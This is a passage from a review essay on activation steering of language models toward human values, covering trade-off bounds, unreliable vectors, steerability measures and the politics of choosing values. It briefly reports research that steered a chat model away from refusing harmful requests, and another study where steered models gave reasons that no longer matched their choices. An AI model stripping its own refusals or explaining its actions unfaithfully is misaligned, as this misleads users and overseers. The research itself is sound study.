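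Making the vectors perpendicular doesn't seem to produce most of the benefit. On the truthfulness questions, a simpler version without the penalties scored 53.8. Adding the penalty for vectors that aren't perpendicular raised this to 54.4, while adding the penalty that keeps gates shut raised it to 56.7. Nguyen and colleagues also report that steering only chosen tokens works better than steering all of them, at 61.9 against 58.1 per cent. But the unsteered scores in that comparison are identical to those they give elsewhere for Qwen 2.5 7B, so the comparison may mix results from two models.

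The accuracy tests measured one quality at a time, and nobody has to choose between truthfulness and a lack of bias as the woman must choose between telling her father and keeping quiet. Gates would help her most if different words in her question were relevant to different values. But in "Should I tell my father that he is dying?", the word "tell" is relevant to both self-direction and tradition, so both gates would open there and both vectors would apply to the same token.

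### A different mixture for each user

A system could also mix the vectors differently for each user instead of giving everyone the same answer. Diaconescu (2026) tested this in *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, using PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. The thesis gives the model as Llama 3.1 8B, but the prompts used a chat format, which suggests an instruct version.

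Diaconescu made four vectors from pairs of preferred and rejected replies that differed in toxicity, insults to identity, profanity or threats. Each user's weights on these vectors depended on which of the four qualities were common in the replies the user disliked. The weights were never negative and added to 1, so users differed only in their proportions of the same four vectors.

The test used 197 records, each with a reply the user preferred and one the user liked less. Steering succeeded if it raised the log-probability of the preferred reply by more than that of the other. It succeeded in 59.9 per cent of records with the user's own mixture and in 54.3 per cent with one vector for everybody, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Each figure has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the gap of 5.6 points is within sampling error. The 59.9 per cent is also the best result from several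 steering strengths, so it's probably a little too high. A useful control would give each user somebody else's weights. If the success rate stayed near 60 per cent, the gain would not depend on individual preferences.

In another version, Diaconescu learned positive and negative weights from users' choices. The vectors then largely cancelled each other out, leaving mixtures with an average length of 0.059, compared with 1.59 for the shared vector. Even when Diaconescu greatly increased the strength to compensate, this version succeeded in only 55.3 per cent of records.

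### Who chooses the values?

Even if these methods worked perfectly, someone would still have to decide whether, and how much, tradition should count in the father's case. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that techniques treated as engineering contain "an unavoidable political philosophy". On this view, a system trained to win the approval of a panel of raters is aligned with that procedure, which may not be just. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that appealing to values everyone shares doesn't settle the matter either, because such values are too abstract to guide a system. The woman and her brothers, for example, all care about their father's welfare but disagree about what it requires.

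In VISPA, a technical step can amount to this kind of decision without anyone intending it. On the situations used to test coverage, its classifier put harmfulness among the top six values 66 per cent of the time, tradition 11 per cent, and ubuntu (an African ethic of shared humanity) less than 1 per cent. On the questions used for distributional pluralism, tradition made the top six only 0.3 per cent of the time, so VISPA would rarely represent the brothers' view. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) warns of this situation, in which a system's outputs are pluralistic but the people affected have no authority over its categories. Adding a 32nd value to VISPA is technically easy, but someone must have the right to add it.

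Letting users set their own weights moves the decision to them, but Diaconescu asks who has the authority to draw the line between customisation and public safety. In the dilemma, the daughter's settings would also shape advice about what her father is told.

The main reply is that explicit steering strengths at least make the choice visible. After ordinary preference training, nobody can look up how much weight a model gives to tradition, whereas a steering strength is a number that people can inspect, dispute and change. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) similarly defends explicit methods of combining values because others can audit and update them. It also concedes that who sits on a jury and how it votes affect whose values count, and that an appearance of democracy could hide an unrepresentative result. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) adds that people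 deliberating about a real conflict of values should be able to see it.

But a steering strength can differ greatly from its effect. In the numerical example, a strength of 1 for self-direction moved the model away from self-direction. Developers who want to be open about a system's values would therefore have to publish both the strengths and how much the system's answers change on each value when all the vectors are active. The brothers could then see how little weight their custom gets, though they would still need some way to contest it.

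## When does steering fail, and what does it cost?

A vector that moves a model towards tradition also changes activations that the model uses for law, arithmetic and grammar. Besides affecting other values and conflicting with other vectors, steering can therefore make a model worse at tasks unrelated to values. It can also fail, and the reason for a failure matters when judging whether the model has the orientation at all.

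### Two bounds on the trade-off

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, proved one bound on the benefit of steering and another on its cost. They measure the benefit with a score *B*, the probability of answers that show the target behaviour minus the probability of answers that show its opposite. It runs from −1 to 1. If *B*₀ is the score without steering and *r* is the steering strength, then

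*B*(*r*) ≥ tanh(*k* · *r* + artanh(*B*₀))

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, and artanh is its inverse. The slope *k* depends on how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer and on how much it changes the last layer. (The proof gives a slope half as large as the one in the theorem's statement, which rescales the strength but leaves the curve's shape the same.)

Suppose *k* is 1 and a model shows the behaviour in a quarter of its answers, so *B*₀ is −0.5. Since artanh(−0.5) is −0.55, the score is at least tanh(0.45), or 0.42, at strength 1 and at least tanh(1.45), or 0.90, at strength 2. This bound rises nearly linearly in the middle of the curve and flattens near the top. It also rises slowly at first if the model hardly ever shows the behaviour. With a *B*₀ of −0.99, it reaches only −0.93 at strength 1 and −0.57 at strength 2. Bigelow and colleagues' belief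 model has the same curve, because adding a constant inside tanh adds a constant to the log-odds.

The cost is the fall in the probability *P* of a correct answer to an unrelated question:

*P*(*r*) ≤ *P*₀ / (*P*₀ + (1 − *P*₀) · *a* · (1 + *c*²*r*²/2))

*P*₀ is the probability without steering, and *c* measures how much noise the vector adds to the answers. The number *a* is at most 1, and the bound is looser when *a* is smaller. The table applies both bounds with *k* = 1, *c* = 0.5, *P*₀ = 0.8 and *a* = 1:

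| Strength | Behaviour score, at least | Correct answer, at most | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.795 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.780 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.727 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.571 | 22.9 |

Doubling the strength from 0.5 to 1 quadruples the loss. In this example, the first two units of strength add 1.40 to the score but lose 7.3 points, while the next two add only 0.10 and lose another 15.6 points.

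An unrelated vector makes some wrong answers more likely and others less likely, relative to the right one. These changes nearly cancel, leaving a small rise in the wrong answers' average weight that grows with the square of the steering strength. For example, if the vector multiplies the weights of two equally likely wrong answers by e^0.1 and e^−0.1, their average weight rises by 0.5 per cent. At twice the strength, the factors are e^0.2 and e^−0.2, and the average rises by 2 per cent.

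### Where the assumptions may fail

The proofs need three assumptions:

- The change in the last layer is proportional to the steering strength.
- That change favours every answer that shows the behaviour over every answer that shows its opposite, by at least a fixed margin.
- On unrelated questions, the change affects the likeliest answers at random.

Wolf and colleagues checked these on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 13B. The first held approximately at small steering strengths. For the third, the noise on the ten most likely answers was roughly normally distributed and grew in proportion to the steering strength.

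The first bound depends mainly on the second assumption, under which the vector already pushes in the right direction on the question at hand. Wolf and colleagues also prove a version of the bound for vectors that separate the answers imperfectly, but no version helps with a question on which the vector pushes in the wrong direction.

The third assumption fails when the question is related to what the vector changes. For example, a vector for tradition would not have a random effect on answers about a traditional remedy. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) gives an example where the relation helps. Its vectors are meant to improve reasoning, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's accuracy on common-sense and maths questions rose with steering strength, then began to fall at the highest strength tested.

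The second bound is also looser than it looks in the table. It holds for a given question with probability 1 − 2/*T*, where *T* is the number of likely answers, so with ten likely answers it can fail a fifth of the time. Wolf and colleagues' fits put *a* at 0.5 or less. With *a* at 0.5, the ceiling in the example starts at 0.89 and doesn't fall to 0.80, where the model actually starts, until the strength is about 2.8. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that weak steering does any harm.

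The experiments support the shape of both curves. Wolf and colleagues steered the base model towards refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with racist statements, and steered the chat model the opposite way. By strength 2.5, the behaviour scores had moved from negative to positive. The probability of correct answers on subjects such as international law and medical genetics fell roughly along a parabola, as did performance on programming problems. The constants are less certain, because fitting the first curve gave slopes between 0.5 and 3, while estimates from the separation of the answers gave 0.1 to 0.4.

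### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later work also finds that strong steering does damage, but how much depends on the vector, the method and the test. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), which studied mostly instruct models, scores on the knowledge test MMLU inevitably fall as the strength of a vector for "evil" increases.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method lowered the MMLU score of Llama 3.3 70B, an instruct model, by 16 points when steering it towards honesty. The same method did little damage when steering towards compassion. It changes only tokens whose activations fall on the wrong side of a boundary, but for honesty the activations of neutral text fell on that side too, so the method changed text that needed no correction. Other methods that steer only below a threshold, such as activation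 capping, could have the same problem with a value that most text doesn't express.

MMLU was the most sensitive of the three ability tests in that study. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), by contrast, treats MMLU as insensitive to steering strength and relies mainly on maths problems that the model must work through in writing. A small loss on one test is therefore weak evidence that a vector is harmless. Developers need at least one test where the model picks an answer and one where it writes at length, since a mistake early in a long solution can make the rest wrong.

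The harm to a model's performance also depends on how long the steering lasts. Zhu and Zhu briefly steered OLMo 3 7B, apparently an instruct version. When they extended the steering to more tokens, the model refused harmful requests slightly more often, but its score on a harder version of MMLU fell further.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) explains the damage differently from Wolf and colleagues. During training, a model's activations come to occupy a limited region, and a large push moves them outside it, where the later layers can no longer process them properly. Both accounts predict little harm at low strength, so a plot of accuracy against strength does little to distinguish them. They differ in what they predict for a method that adjusts the push to keep activations inside the region. Such a method should avoid most of the damage if leaving the region is the problem, but should help less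 if the problem is random noise on the answers, as Wolf and colleagues propose.

### Vectors that push some answers the wrong way

Steering can improve a model's behaviour on average and still fail on many inputs. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan et al. (2024) found that a vector's effect varies widely between inputs and that some behaviours hardly respond. Brumley et al. and Pres et al. reported related problems in the same year.

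In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often steering backfires. They used contrastive activation addition on Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruct model, with 36 multiple-choice datasets about personality, politics, ethics and risky behaviour. For each dataset, they made vectors from 250 examples and tested them on 500 others. On average, vectors made by every method moved the answers in the intended direction. But for about a third of the test questions, steering made the intended answer less likely relative to the alternative. This share ranged from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst.

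These figures count even slight movement in the wrong direction, so they don't mean that a third of the model's answers changed for the worse. Such movement is still a serious problem for value orientations, which have to be consistent across questions. A model that becomes more traditional on marriage, schooling and holidays but less so on inheritance has a higher average score for tradition without having a traditionalist's outlook.

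### Why some values steer better than others

Braun and colleagues found two signs of a good steering vector in the activations. First, in the datasets that steered well, the difference between the activations for the two answers pointed in a similar direction for every question. In the worst datasets, many of these differences were nearly at right angles to the steering vector. Second, when the researchers projected the activations onto the line between the averages for the two kinds of answer, the two kinds formed distinct clusters in the good datasets and overlapped in the bad ones.

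Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested such measures more widely, on six instruct models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. Their outcome, steerability, is the slope of a line fitted to the model's preference for the target answer at different steering strengths. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

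SNR = ‖*v*‖² / (spread of the target answers + spread of the other answers)

Here ‖*v*‖ is the length of the steering vector, and the spread is the variance of the activations, summed over all entries. In the worked example, the average difference for tradition was (3, 4), so ‖*v*‖² is 25. The two traditional answers, (5, 6) and (4, 7), have a spread of 0.5, and so do the other two, so the ratio is 25.

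These are the correlations with steerability, over all combinations of dataset and layer:

| Measure | What it captures | Correlation in the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | Distance between the two averages relative to the spread | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Mean alignment | Agreement between each pair's difference and the vector | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| Manifold capacity | How easily the two clouds of activations can be separated | 0.47 to 0.76 |
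| Intrinsic dimension | Number of independent ways in which the differences vary | 0.16 to 0.39 |

With all the models pooled, the signal-to-noise ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in steerability. The correlation barely changed when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset or the layer.

Part of this correlation may be an artifact of how the vectors were scaled. Each vector was multiplied by the steering strength without first being normalized to a common length, so longer vectors, which also have higher ratios, gave a bigger push at every strength. Mean alignment is better evidence that the geometry matters, because it ignores length and predicts nearly as well. Neither measure shows whether the steered text stays fluent, since all the tests were multiple choice.

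Steering also works better for some targets than for others. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting for different kinds of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting Llama 3.1 8B scored 87.9. For character types, steering scored 67.1. For public figures, it scored only 51.4, against 89.1 for prompting. The study suggests that a vector can strengthen a disposition but can't easily supply knowledge or a complex identity that the context has not brought up.

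A value orientation includes both a disposition, such as respect for custom, and knowledge, such as what a Confucian and a Catholic would each say about burial. A vector might therefore make a model more traditional without making it faithful to any particular tradition.

### Predicting success from the output

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) studies mainly base models. Its test uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, skipping the layers in between. If the correct next word already ranks first for many prompts, the concept is in a form that the output step can use directly.

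Billa tested 24 pairs of simple concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood. In five models, the rank correlation between the best logit-lens accuracy in any layer and the largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. Many of the concepts scored close to zero on both measures, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5 in the two smaller models for which Billa stresses this problem, but it stayed above 0.8 in the larger ones.

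In Gemma 2 2B, steering raised the probability of the target continent by 0.20, but it had almost no effect for "ancient" against "modern" or "dangerous" against "safe". The test measures only the probability of one particular word, so it could miss a change in tradition or security, the values these pairs seem close to. For example, a model could become more cautious in its advice without becoming more likely to write "dangerous".

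Billa's best layers were also near the end of the model, whereas Abootorabi and colleagues steered values successfully in the middle layers of base models. The middle layers can influence a choice between two long answers through the later layers' computations. A low logit-lens score is therefore a reason to expect steering to fail with single words, but not yet a reason to expect it to fail with values.

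Billa also trained ordinary linear probes, which classified the concepts with more than 93 per cent accuracy in every layer, including early layers where steering had no effect. This is direct evidence from a base model that reading a concept easily in a layer doesn't guarantee that adding its direction there will steer the model.

### Stated values and decisions

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering affects choices as well as words. They made vectors from text about values in the abstract and tested them on concrete situations. They used six instruct models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and ten values, including patriotism, equality, individualism, curiosity and courage.

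For each value, Zhang, Kang and colleagues collected 800 short explanations, half about the value and half about unrelated things. GPT-4o rated each word's relevance to the value from 0 to 6, and the researchers trained linear probes to predict these ratings from the activations. They then applied the probes to stories about events and to the models' reasoning about dilemmas. Scores were highest when the probe and the text concerned the same value. Averaged over the values, the highest score for a mismatched pair was 20 to 32 per cent below the matching score for stories, depending on the model, and 22 to 30 per cent below it for reasoning about dilemmas.

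Adding a probe's direction to the activations also changed what the models chose. Each story ended with two possible actions, one of which expressed the value. Without steering, the models chose that action about half the time. The share rose when the researchers added the direction and fell when they subtracted it. Steering shifted the models' answers in the same way when the researchers asked whether an event was related to the value. In one story, a baker whose son is a soldier gives soldiers an extra bun. Qwen3 8B at first answered that this had nothing to do with patriotism, but when steered, it answered that the two were related.

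The effects are hard to compare with those of other studies, because *BACH-V* plots them for each value without an overall average. They would also be smaller over all stories, since *BACH-V* left out those on which a model was already nearly certain. In every dilemma, option A is the action that expresses the value, so the effects could reflect a mere preference for A. This is unlikely, because the probes' training data contained no answer letters, but swapping the options would have ruled it out.

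In one clear exception, steering did not change the models' judgements of whether an abstract passage was about a value. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that these questions were too easy. The relevant passages discuss the value openly and the others are unrelated to it, so few cases were close enough for steering to change the answer. For the stories, the researchers had deliberately kept the close cases.

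Some of the changed judgements also seem to reflect sensitivity to a word more than a change of values. One story describes a scientist whose work was sustained "not by courage" but by ego. When steered towards courage, Qwen3 8B answered that the story was related to courage because the story mentions courage. The choices between actions are better evidence, although each is a single answer about what the model would do.

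*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) tests steering in a setting closer to real decisions: games in which a model chooses how generous to be to another agent. Steering towards altruism made the model act more generously and give more altruistic explanations. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects. At high steering strength, the model's stated reasons sometimes no longer matched its choice. In those cases, someone who read only the explanations would misjudge the effect of steering.

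### Longer tasks

In a task with many steps, a steering vector has to keep working as the situation changes. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) tested this on three models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in a grid world and a simulated online shop. "Value" here means how good an action's expected outcome is, not a moral priority. A probe read this value from the activations, and steering pushed the model towards the better action. Results improved in both settings, but in the shop the models got stuck in loops only slightly less often than without steering.

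One likely reason is that the probe for the shop ranked pairs of actions correctly only about 80 per cent of the time. If a controller is right 80 per cent of the time at each step and its errors are independent, it gets ten steps in a row right only 11 per cent of the time. Errors could also compound over a long task if a value vector pushes some inputs the wrong way.

Evidence about steering human values in long tasks comes from prompts rather than steering vectors. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) gave agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, all instruct models, a target ranking of five moral foundations that differed as much as possible from the one each agent normally showed. With an instruction in the prompt, an average of 1.3 of the five foundations matched their target positions, compared with 1 expected from random shuffling. Building the ranking into the skill files of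 the agent's software raised the average to 3.7.

A request that changes a model's answers to a questionnaire may have little effect on how it ranks its priorities when it acts as an agent. Activation steering could work better, because it acts at every step and doesn't depend on the model retaining an instruction, though its damage to general ability could make it work worse by accumulating over those steps. Running the same agents with a steering vector for each foundation, and recording their rankings and how many tasks they complete, would show which effect is larger.

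### Which limits apply to base models?

Wolf and colleagues found the trade-off between steering and general ability in both a base model and an instruct model. Billa found that, in base models, some simple concepts resist steering and a good probe doesn't guarantee a good steering vector. The evidence for the other limits comes only from instruct models. These limits are the share of questions whose answers move the wrong way, the link between separation and steerability across many behaviours, the mismatch between reasons and choices, and the difficulties with long tasks.

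Researchers could easily use experiments like Abootorabi and colleagues' to measure how often steering backfires in base models, by counting the questions on which it makes the value-laden answer less likely. The count would show whether their average gains of about 10 points on Qwen came from most questions or from a few.

### Three explanations of a failed attempt

When a vector fails, the model may lack the orientation, it may represent it in a way that no single direction captures, or the researcher may have made the vector badly. The first check is whether there was room for improvement, since a model that already gives the target answer 95 per cent of the time can't move much. After that, four tests help to separate the explanations:

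| Test | Orientation absent | Present but not linear | Vector badly made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put real answers from the group in the prompt, then ask about other topics | No better than guessing | Works | Works |
| Train linear and more flexible probes, then test them on new topics | Both fail | Only the flexible probe works | Both work |
| Copy all the activations from a successfully prompted run into a neutral one | Nothing to copy | Works | Works |
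| Make a new vector from more and better-matched pairs | Fails | Fails | Works |

No single row is decisive. A flexible probe can learn a pattern from its training examples that the model never uses, so it needs to be compared with a probe trained on shuffled labels. If the model is bad at using examples of any kind, its failure to adopt a value orientation from examples in the prompt is weak evidence that the orientation is absent.

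Poor separation between the two kinds of answer has more than one possible explanation. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, attributes unreliable steering to behaviours that a straight line approximates badly. But Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations in which a true direction always existed, hidden among other features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched that direction. A low ratio can therefore occur when the direction exists but the difference in means estimates it poorly.

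More data can help tell these cases apart. If the problem is random noise, vectors from separate halves of the examples will disagree, and adding examples will improve the vectors. Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 were almost identical, with cosine similarities above 0.99. Their main experiments used 250, so random noise probably doesn't explain the steering failures they found.

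A thousand examples that consistently confuse tradition with religion will give a very stable vector for the wrong thing. Changing the form of the prompts produced vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, although they steered about equally well. At least some of those vectors must contain a good deal that comes from the prompt rather than the behaviour.

Dang and Masud's self-expression vector is suitable for these tests because, in the instruct version of Qwen, it moved answers about work towards self-expression and answers about law away from it. One could make separate vectors from the work dilemmas and the law dilemmas. If each works on new dilemmas about its own subject but the two point in different directions, the model has no single direction for self-expression. If a vector made from pairs written in a uniform style moves answers on both subjects towards self-expression,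 the original vector was badly made. If the model can't answer consistently across work and law even with real people's answers in its prompt, it may not have learned that outlook.
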